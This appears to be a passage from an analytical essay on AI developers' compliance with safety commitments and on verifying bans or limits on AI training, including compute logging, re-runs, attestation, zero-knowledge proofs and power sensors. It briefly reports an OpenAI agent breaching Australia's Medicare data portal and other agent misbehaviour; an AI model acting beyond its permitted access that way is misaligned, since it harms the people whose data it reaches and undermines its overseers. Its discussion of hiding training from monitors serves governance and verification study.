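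METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace since October 2025 at about twice the earlier rate, although Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

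Since 1.97 is less than 2, Anthropic's public statement may have been true. But the company was at fault for leaving out the doubt, which only someone with access to the private version could have known about. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, went further and read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, the company said that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models. The change could reflect an understatement in August, a fast-moving field or both.

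Other parts of this episode count in Anthropic's favour. Its policy clearly requires an outside review only once the company concludes that a model crosses the threshold, yet Anthropic gave METR the private report and let it publish criticism. METR (2026) had found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic redacted nothing from their review.

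The August report also disclosed what may be the plainest lapse in Anthropic's record. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had promised to maintain this kind of protection whatever its rivals did, and it apparently didn't notice the gap for most of a year. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful that the company had revealed alarming things it didn't have to.

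Anthropic makes up so much of the known record partly because it publishes a lot. Disclosure raises a company's score in the assessment by Wang and colleagues, but it makes the company look worse in a list of known lapses. Comparing companies without allowing for this would favour those that disclose less.

### Laws and late reports

Companies have more to lose by breaking a law than by breaking a promise, but laws on frontier AI are still new. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, which is small for these companies. Suppose a company would lose $10 million by delaying a release to complete the tests its framework requires. Counting only the fine, it would be $9 million better off skipping the tests, even if it were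 certain to be caught. Customers and investors may also penalise it.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required them only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. The allegation is not a finding by the state, but it illustrates a weakness in the law. OpenAI wrote the framework it has to follow, so it could write the next version to suit its own reading.

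The European Union's rules carry heavier penalties, up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how well they comply. Most leading American developers signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply with the safety rules. Meta refused, but it must still follow the law.

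A government that relies on a company to report its own failures may learn of them late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

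Such a delay can come partly from failing to notice a breach, which better logs would help with, and partly from reluctance to admit it, which penalties for late reporting would help with. Either way, three months would be too slow for an agreement on training, because a developer could finish a forbidden run in that time. OpenAI has been more open since then. Fortune reported that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving.

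### The White House Accord

The newest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) describes it as a one-page document that calls for "robust internal controls" and partnerships with outside auditors. The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

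On 3 December the White House said that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they might apply.

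In the Brookings Institution article *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor whose scope is set by the company might confirm that the company had followed its procedures but be unable to say whether they were any good. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly argues that the pact needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

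The deadlines are still an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had few definite tests and no monitoring. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role and allow the public to verify them. Hiring an auditor by a certain date is precise, and outsiders should be able to check it if the companies name their auditors. But it is also easy, so even 100 percent compliance by the six companies would be very little evidence of whether they would accept a limit on training.

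### How to read a compliance record

Scholars of international law have argued since the 1990s about how to respond to unreliable compliance. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes held that states generally mean to keep the treaties they sign. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, and the time that changes take, rather than to deliberate violation. They therefore preferred to clarify obligations, share information and help struggling governments than to impose sanctions, which they thought were costly and seldom worked well.

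George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance may be high because states mostly sign treaties that ask for little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty usually gives each party more to gain by cheating while the others comply, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. Evidence that states keep shallow treaties without enforcement therefore doesn't show that they would keep deep ones.

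In the model's terms, their point is that a rule's benefit depends on *q* − *u*, not on *q* alone. Suppose 95 percent of companies would publish their models' capabilities anyway and a rule raises this to 100 percent. Compliance is perfect, but the rule has changed the behaviour of only one company in 20. A security rule that raised good practice from 20 to 60 percent would look like a failure by comparison, even though it changed the behaviour of eight times as many companies.

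The AI record partly supports both sides. Vague wording was a major reason why the researchers scoring the White House commitments disagreed, and Anthropic seems to have missed the gap in its classifiers by accident. Both cases fit Chayes and Chayes's account. Anthropic's promise to pause fits the account of Downs and his colleagues better. The promise was the most demanding part of the policy, and the company withdrew it when keeping it seemed to risk falling behind.

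It is harder to tell whether the August report reflects honest confusion or self-interest. Anthropic admits that its threshold for automated research has been difficult to define, and it has revised the definition repeatedly. Honest errors should sometimes make a company look worse than it is, so the direction of the errors can help distinguish the two. In August the public wording erred on the reassuring side, but a single case isn't enough to show a pattern.

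AI developers have a poor record of keeping to rules that nobody checks, but outsiders could reduce most of the known kinds of failure by writing clearer requirements, testing whether safeguards are running, or comparing public statements with the private evidence. Supporters of having no rule would need to show that the burden of these measures would outweigh the harm they prevented. For precautions that work, the evidence so far favours a checked rule over both a promise and no rule, though it comes mainly from a few American companies and includes almost nothing about Chinese ones.

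Developers' record of compliance is less helpful for choosing between a checked rule and a ban. If most breaches come from confusion or carelessness, inspectors could raise *q*, the share of developers who take the precautions, fairly cheaply. But the same developers would probably obey a clear ban, so *v*, the share who would defy one, would be low too. If most breaches are deliberate, many of the developers who ignored the precautions might also defy a ban, and either rule would need strong enforcement. If inspectors raised *q* to 90 percent and only 5 percent of developers would defy a ban, the checked rule would probably still be better for an ordinary danger, since the harm would have to be 19 times the benefit to justify a ban. For a danger of extinction, the ban would be better unless inspectors could reduce careless work under the checked rule to the same 5 percent.

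## Whether a ban on training is easier to check than a limit on it

A ban would compare better with a checked rule if it were also easier to check, because fewer developers would defy it if they expected inspectors to catch them. Supporters of bans have a straightforward reason to expect this, since an inspector who finds one example of something a treaty forbids completely has found a violation. If the treaty allows a limited amount, the inspector has to measure how much there is and persuade others that the measurement is right.

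### Missiles and nuclear tests

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. An earlier version would have let each side keep 100 warheads on such missiles outside Europe. American officials preferred a full ban partly because they thought it would be easier to verify. If the treaty had allowed 100 warheads, a satellite photograph of a Soviet SS-20 missile in Siberia would have proved little unless analysts could also count the rest. Under the ban, a single SS-20 would have been a violation once both sides had destroyed their stocks in 1991.

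Inspectors still had to tell banned missiles from lawful ones. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, and it kept making a longer-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's from outside. The treaty therefore let American inspectors live beside the factory for up to 13 years and X-ray large containers as they left, and the two governments quarrelled over how the inspectors used the scanner. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, which were also banned. The Americans then had to argue about whether anyone had broken the rule, because the Soviet Union said it had handed the missiles over before signing the treaty and they were no longer its own.

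The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 allowed the same two countries to conduct underground nuclear tests of up to 150 kilotons. Seismologists estimated an explosion's yield from the strength of its seismic waves, but the conversion depends on the rock. Waves weaken more under the American test site in Nevada than under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a formula based on Nevada made Soviet tests look too large. Seismic magnitude rises by roughly 0.75 when the yield rises tenfold. Overlooking a magnitude difference of 0.3 between the sites would therefore multiply the estimated yield by 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and make a lawful 100-kiloton test look like a 250-kiloton one.

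In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, but many seismologists thought the Soviet tests were lawful. The two governments had agreed to overlook one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because weapon designers can't predict yields exactly, but this didn't resolve disagreements about the measurements. The dispute eased only after American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990, with a new protocol that allowed on-site measurements.

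The contrast supports the argument for a ban, but setting the limit at zero explains only part of the difference. A missile is a large object with no civilian use, whereas analysts have to infer an underground explosion from vibrations. A complete ban on tests would have removed the need to measure yields, but inspectors would still have had to tell small explosions from earthquakes, a problem that troubled the negotiators in 1963. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion but does not define "nuclear explosion". In 2019 the head of an American intelligence agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the "zero-yield" standard. Russia denied this.

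### What a sighting proves

A ban makes inspection easier when it removes lawful activity that could be mistaken for cheating. The more often lawful activity produces a signal, the weaker that signal is as evidence of cheating. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is cheating, and that its monitors would detect a certain signal 90 percent of the time if so. If lawful activity produced the same signal only 0.5 percent of the time, detecting it would raise the chance of cheating to about 90 percent. If lawful activity produced it 10 percent of the time, the chance would rise to only 32 percent, which might justify a closer look but not sanctions.

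The table orders four possible rules for AI, starting with the one that removes the most innocent explanations.

| Rule | What would suggest a breach | Lawful activity that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips switched off | Power use, heat or network traffic at a closed data centre | Ordinary computing in the same building |
| Inference allowed, all training banned | Answers that no approved model would give, or heavy traffic between groups of chips | Producing large amounts of text or video for customers |
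| Training allowed below a compute threshold | Chip-hours that add up to a run above the threshold | Several smaller runs, or inefficient use of many chips |
| A cap on the share of compute spent on improving models | Too many chip-hours on research that improves models | Safety research, testing and customer service |

A rule that chips must be switched off is the easiest to check. According to Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, one H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much as a large town. Inspectors could notice that much power use without learning anything about the owner's software. The tools for checking what running chips are doing aren't ready, as David (in Somerville) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), so a pause today would probably mean shutting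 data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A serious drawback is that this would also end the AI services people already use.

A ban on training that still allows inference would keep those services, but it would again give developers an innocent explanation for running their chips. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many problems, scores the attempts and uses the scores to adjust the model. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can look just like answering customers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that the growing amount of compute used for inference may serve outside users or a training programme within the laboratory. Cryptographers are developing proofs that an answer came from a particular model, such as those in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), but an inspector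 can't determine from such a proof whether the developer then used the answer to train a model on other chips.

A compute threshold allows some training, so inspectors have to measure how much took place, and they can face the same problem as the seismologists. Suppose they know that a developer ran 1,000 H100s for 20 days. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the total is about 7 × 10^23, below a limit of 10^24. If the developer's software was 50% more efficient, the total is just above the limit. The inspectors would have the same evidence in both cases, and the developer knows the efficiency better than they do.

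Developers can also divide up the work. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine several loopholes in legal thresholds, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), distillation (training one model on another's answers) and enlarging an already trained model. A developer might train a model with 6 × 10^23 operations and later improve it using 6 × 10^23 more. Even if inspectors count the operations accurately, whether this is one run above the limit or two below it depends on how the rule is worded.

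### A draft treaty with a low limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, published a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in November 2025. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence for as long as it remains too dangerous, possibly for decades, but it wouldn't ban all training. It would forbid runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

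The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checking, though the two countries could also gather their own intelligence. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) together outside a monitored facility. An earlier version that Scher presented in August 2025 set the limit at eight. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities.

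The chip limit and the training limit fit together fairly well. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring is not a practical way to make a forbidden run, because sixteen H100s would need about five years to carry out 10^24 operations. They would need only 18 days to reach 10^22, so their owner could do some training that requires approval without inspectors seeing it, but the treaty could probably survive breaches of that size. Even the forbidden level is only a tenth of the 10^25 operations above which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which leaves some margin for measurement errors. The 150-kiloton limit had no comparable margin, because both countries tested close to it.

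Better algorithms would shrink the margin by letting developers achieve more with the same number of operations. The draft therefore also restricts research into AI algorithms, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. They propose checking on these people through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Inspectors would also confirm that monitored training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be a sign of forbidden research.

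Scher called checking the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Inspectors would find the ban harder to check than the numerical limits in the same draft, because a researcher working out a forbidden algorithm looks much like one working on a self-driving car.

### Stopping all training first

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies in several countries would publish all their AI research and advance slowly together. Most of Plan A is therefore a conditional rule, but it begins with a ban. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country would first declare its computing infrastructure, and then the whole world would pause new training runs, probably through inference-only verification. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t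 go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines this as checking that monitored chips only run permitted models.

Starting there makes technical sense because a finished model doesn't change, so inspectors can sample its answers and check whether an approved model would have produced them. A model in training changes constantly, and inspectors would have to follow the changes and know which ones the rule allowed. Inference-only checks might also be ready sooner. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that any one of several restrictions on data centres would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way round them, unless AI greatly sped up their research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* puts the necessary monitoring technology one to two years away.

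The AI Futures Project, which calls an indefinite halt Plan S, doesn't want the pause to be permanent. According to the short summary, a permanent halt would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades, perhaps leaving the world in a worse position to negotiate, and a secret project would be more likely to succeed the longer the halt lasted.

Lui supports work on inference-only checks but warned in December 2026 against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into them. Checking training is arguably more demanding, but it would allow some training to continue. Plan A gives a reason to heed this warning, because governments that reached the end of the pause without the tools to check training would have to either prolong a ban they expected to fail or let training resume without adequate checks. To avoid that choice, they would need to develop both sets of tools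 from the start, even though they could use the inference-only ones first.

A ban on training also leaves a lot of computing power available if the agreement breaks down. Larsen (2026) reports in *Plan A* that Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought compared this to "dry tinder". Larsen suggests a version of the plan that mainly limits computing power instead of algorithms, and he thinks it would also be easier to enforce. The agreement would then again rely more on things inspectors can count.

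### Limiting the share of compute

Members of the AI Futures Project also have a less drastic proposal that a single country could adopt, called verified compute allocation disclosures. Companies would regularly report how they use their compute, and outside auditors would check the reports. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every rule short of switching the chips off would need something similar. Auditors must confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company says, and that the company isn't using any others. A ban on training would need the same checks, because a company could use its declared chips for inference and train a model on undeclared ones.

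*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the records a company would keep. The company would log every job its chips perform, with the chip-hours, chip type, time and person or account responsible. For a research job, the log would also include the code and datasets. For inference, it would identify the model, show whether the answers feed into training, and include a transcript unless the customer's terms prevented this. The company would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and the company might publish the totals every two weeks.

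In Dean and Larsen's example, a company first spends 66 percent of its compute on capabilities research, including 2 percent on answers to customers that it later uses in training. Another 19 percent serves customers, 4 percent runs filters against misuse, 4 percent goes to other research and 7 percent is idle. The company then cuts capabilities research to 20 percent, raises the share for customers to 51 percent, and gives the filters and other research 11 percent each. The company might accept this more easily than a shutdown, since it could sell more of its existing service.

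In a companion post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think the delay would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up something more lasting.

Dean and Larsen accept that a company that tried hard to cheat could defeat their basic method. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent, though this is an estimate for a system that doesn't exist yet. If it means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported spending 20 percent on capabilities research could be spending 26 percent, or 30 percent more than it reported. That would weaken the cap, but the company would still be far below its original 66 percent.

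The same error would ruin a ban on training. If a company had a million H100s, 6 percent would be 60,000 chips, which could carry out 10^25 operations in about five days. Under a ban, any training that inspectors find is stronger evidence of a violation, but they must also be able to detect much smaller violations. A cap meant to slow research can still achieve much of that slowdown even if auditors miss some violations.

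### Deciding what a job is for

An estimate of the error also depends on sorting the jobs correctly, which is the weakest part of the scheme. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that they can't give a crisp definition and that many edge cases exist. A team that studies why a model makes false statements may discover how to make it reason better, and a filter that catches misuse might also help select training data. A strict auditor could put much of a company's safety research under the cap, while a lenient one could let the company relabel its capabilities research as safety research.

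Dean and Larsen point out that staff could also misclassify jobs without meaning to deceive anyone. They suggest that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to compute. If a tenth of the compute outside that category were really going to capabilities research, the sample would include at least one such project about 96 percent of the time. But readers would have to recognise it from the company's own description.

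The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could check now or in the near future. That seems plausible for counting chip-hours and seeing which team used them. The purpose of the work is harder to establish, because two honest auditors could know everything about an experiment and still disagree about whether it was capabilities research. Seismologists could also disagree about the yield of a Soviet test, but there was a true figure, and they got closer to it by measuring explosions on site.

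A cap could apply only under certain conditions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), for example, proposes shifting resources away from automated AI research if that research passes a risk threshold. This could avoid slowing useful work too early, but inspectors would have to judge whether a company had crossed the threshold as well as check how it then used its chips.

### Defining a ban by its outcome

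Some campaigners would avoid technical limits by banning artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer Katalina Hernandez objects in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025) that this rule couldn't take effect until after the harm, when nobody would be left to enforce it. If a regulator acted on a forecast of extinction, the company would dispute it. Hernandez wants the law to forbid measurable precursors, much as nuclear rules use quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Otherwise, company lawyers will look for gaps, as they do to help multinationals avoid tax.

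Hernandez is right that a ban needs a trigger that inspectors can recognise in time. But the precursors the essay suggests, which include systematic deception and the ability to replicate autonomously, are much harder to measure than plutonium, which an inspector can weigh. Nobody has an equally reliable measure of deception. Hernandez offers these precursors only as illustrations, and regards compute limits as a blunt substitute that companies would learn to get round. Still, chips and operations are the closest equivalents to plutonium that AI has, though they are only a rough guide to danger.

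A ban on training is easier to check than a limit when it also stops the lawful work that could hide a violation. Shutting the data centres stops that work. Allowing only a fixed list of models stops some of it, provided that inspectors can account for the remaining chips and for how the models' answers are used. If a ban covers "superintelligence" or "capabilities research" but similar work continues on the same machines, inspectors are left arguing about which work is banned. In that case, a low limit on chips or operations would probably be easier to check than the ban, because two governments that distrust each other can at least count the same chips.

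## Checking what declared data centres compute

Once inspectors have counted the chips in a data centre, they still have to find out what the chips did. Suppose a company declares a facility with 100,000 H100s, under an agreement that forbids training runs above 10^25 operations. Over a 30-day month, the facility has 72 million chip-hours available. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a run of 10^25 operations would take about 7 million of them. The inspectors can therefore leave some of the month's computing unexplained, but they need good evidence that it comes to fewer than 7 million chip-hours, and that the unexplained hours don't add up to a forbidden run over several months.

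According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the monitor has to confirm that the declared work happened as the company described it, that it followed the rules, and that the facility did no other work. Searching for undeclared facilities is a separate job. The company will want to protect its models, data and code from theft, and much of the design is meant to let the monitor carry out the check without seeing them.

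### Counting the chips

Inspectors start by walking through the building, counting and tagging the chips, and installing cameras so that nobody can move a chip out unnoticed. They learn how many chips of each type the company has, but nothing about what the chips compute. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that governments could begin such inspections immediately if they had access to the buildings.

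A chip could also prove its location remotely. Servers in known places would send it a message, and the chip would sign a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. This would spare the company a visit and reveal only roughly where the chip is. But anyone who extracted the key could have another machine reply from somewhere else, so Scher and Thiergart think the method probably requires better-protected chips. They add that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, as it can for counting chips.

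### Recording the work

The company then logs every job, much as Dean and Larsen propose for their cap on capabilities research. It may not want to hand over the log, which could contain secret code and customers' conversations, so it can instead give the monitor a hash of each entry, a short string of characters calculated from the entry's contents. Any change to the entry will almost certainly change the hash, but nobody can feasibly work out the contents from the hash. The company therefore can't rewrite an entry after learning that the monitor wants to see it.

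The company could still write false entries in its log in the first place. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes tying the log to evidence that the company can't edit. The monitor would capture, hash and timestamp all traffic entering and leaving the data centre. If the monitor later asked about a particular minute, the company would have to show that its declared jobs matched the traffic. The monitor would learn when data moved but not what the data was. This would make it much harder to invent a month of work afterwards, though the monitor would still have to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

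### Re-running a sample

Once it holds the hashes, the monitor chooses some entries at random and checks whether they are true. A few hundred entries are enough to expose a log in which only 1 percent of entries are false. For a job that served customers, the monitor runs the same model on the same prompts and compares the replies. For a training job, the company saves copies of the model at intervals. The monitor starts from one copy, repeats the declared training steps and checks whether the result matches the next copy.

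Recomputation takes fairly little compute. If the company declared 66 million chip-hours and the monitor repeated a thousandth of them, 92 similar chips could finish in a month.

Finding a place to run the check is harder. The company could rig its own machines, and it won't send its best model to a computer that a rival government controls. Scher and Thiergart discuss a "mutually trusted" data centre, which all parties consider secure enough not to leak anything, but they say this would be hard to achieve. Baker and colleagues propose putting the model and data into small clusters that both sides can physically secure. Ideally, the clusters would report only a match or a mismatch.

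Honest work can also fail to match, because computers round their numbers and the order of a sum can affect the answer. A computer that keeps about 16 digits will calculate 10^16 + 1 − 10^16 as 0 if it adds the 1 first, and as 1 if it subtracts first. AI chips do many additions at once, in an order that can vary. A tiny difference may change one word of a reply, and then every word after it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting co-hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that overcomes this problem. A monitor that instead tolerated small mismatches would need to be sure that a different model couldn't pass the check.

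A successful re-run shows that the company described a real computation. But detecting code and data designed to pass a partial re-run is an open problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

### Attestation by the chip

If the monitor could trust the chips, it might not need to repeat the computation. Some chips have a protected area that keeps data encrypted and signs a certificate identifying the code it is running. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that an auditor can compare this certificate with the published fingerprints of approved software. The auditor learns which code ran, while the customers' prompts stay secret.

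A fingerprint is less informative if the code is secret, because the monitor can't tell whether the code is allowed. The company and the monitor could then agree on a checking program to run inside the protected area. It might examine the training code and report only whether the run stayed below the limit.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers the H100's version the most relevant at present, because the protected area is on the AI chip itself, but judges that attestation of AI work needs more research before governments could rely on it. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current versions are usually impractical for large training runs or for serving the largest models, and offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Under a treaty, the attacker could be the chip's owner, who could spend years on the attack.

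### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The monitor doesn't have to trust the machine that did the work. The method works because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it.

Suppose someone claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with 10,000 rows and columns, gives a table *C*. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes 10^12 multiplications. A sceptic can instead choose a random list of 10,000 numbers, *r*, multiply *B* by *r*, and multiply *A* by the result. If this equals *C* times *r*, the claim is almost certainly true. The check takes 3 × 10^8 multiplications, about 3,000 times fewer. Language models consist largely of table multiplications like this one. Zero-knowledge proofs combine random checks with cryptography that hides the secret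 numbers.

Until recently, the proofs took far too long to produce. FlashProve, a prototype Anthropic released in November 2026, produces them much faster. The company that runs a model first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one exact set of weights. Each reply can then come with a proof that those weights produced it.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. A single H100 chip produced proofs for about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. An ordinary processor then checked the proof for a 1,024-token request in about 17 seconds, without needing the model's weights. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

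A proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as the reply, so a company that used 1,000 chips to serve customers would need at least 70,000 more to prove every reply. But FlashProve creates its proofs after the replies (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), so a monitor could demand proofs for only a sample. Proving one reply in a thousand would add 7 to 9.5 percent to the chip time. The company would have to hand over hashes of all its replies before it learned which ones the monitor had chosen.

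Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the prototype can't yet handle requests longer than 1,024 tokens, which rules out many ordinary conversations. According to the article, the team also can't guarantee that its paper, its machine-checked security proofs and the running code all describe the same system, so someone will have to compare them by hand.

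Even perfect proofs would not show that the company did no training, because each proof covers only one reply from one model. The company could supply a valid proof for every reply it sold while using half of its chips to train another model. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use the proofs to confirm that hardware is serving customers, but they would also need to know how much the hardware could have produced. If the chips could generate 100 billion tokens a day and the company could account for 60 billion, 40 percent of their capacity would be unexplained. Lui therefore describes such proofs as a complement to measures that account for undeclared computation.

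Proofs about training itself would help more. Researchers at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are working on proofs of how much computation a training run used, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. A company could use one to show that a declared run was below the limit, but the monitor would still have to rule out other runs.

### Accounting for the remaining chip time

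In the example, the company declares 66 million chip-hours of work and says its chips were idle for the other 6 million. If the sample confirms the declared work, the company appears to have complied, because a forbidden run needs 7 million chip-hours, more than the reported idle time.

But the company may have overstated how long the work took. If it could have finished in 5 percent less time, it had another 3.3 million chip-hours free. Together with the supposedly idle time, that makes 9.3 million, enough for a forbidden run. The monitor therefore needs a good estimate of how quickly the facility could have done the declared work, and Baker and colleagues list this as another unsolved problem. A lower limit would make the accounting harder still, because a run of 10^24 operations would need only 700,000 chip-hours, or about 1 percent of the month's chip-hours.

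An electricity meter can't show exactly how much a data centre computes, even though every operation uses energy and a meter outside the chips doesn't depend on the company's software. The energy an operation uses varies widely with how the chip performs it, which the company controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip. They calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could fail to rule out, even if the monitor already knew that the declared work was real.

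In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 116 percent of what the machine could do at full speed on the declared kind of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. This is a cautious upper limit, but one known schedule would hide at least 41 percent, so a meter on its own is weak evidence.

The limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 percent when the monitor could re-run the declared work under known conditions and impose further restrictions. That is a large improvement, but it may not be enough for a facility with 100,000 H100 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, so if the same percentage applied, the hidden work could reach 10^25 operations in just under three weeks.

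### Limiting the connections

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical, so that the monitor has less to account for. To train one model on thousands of chips, the chips must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's replies are tiny. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a facility into groups of, say, 128 chips. Chips within a group would have fast connections to one another, but the group's connection to the outside would be just fast enough for text.

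Suppose each group could send one megabyte a second, enough for hundreds of thousands of tokens. A single update to a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 800 gigabytes and would take more than nine days to send. A training run needs many thousands of updates. A group of 128 H100s working alone would need about six years to reach 10^25 operations.

The monitor would have to inspect the cables and make sure nobody changed them, but it wouldn't need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough. This approach seems to be one of the better options for an agreement that allows inference but stops large training runs. It would interfere with services such as video generation, which send out much more data than text services do. It would also become less effective if researchers found ways to train models with less communication,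 and Scher and Thiergart consider progress in such distributed training one of the main difficulties for verification.

### Sensors on individual chips

Where the chips keep their fast connections, the monitor could try to recognise training from the electric current each chip draws. Earlier researchers taught software to do this from recordings of both training and permitted work. The software was usually accurate, but it caught only 48 to 88 percent of one kind of disguised training that was absent from the recordings, until they added a second test.

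*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different method, which needs no examples of training. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, answered prompts or trained a small model. The software learned only from recordings of the chip idling and answering prompts, the two activities that the hypothetical operator had declared. It then divided the current into five-second windows and flagged any that looked different from those activities.

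The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

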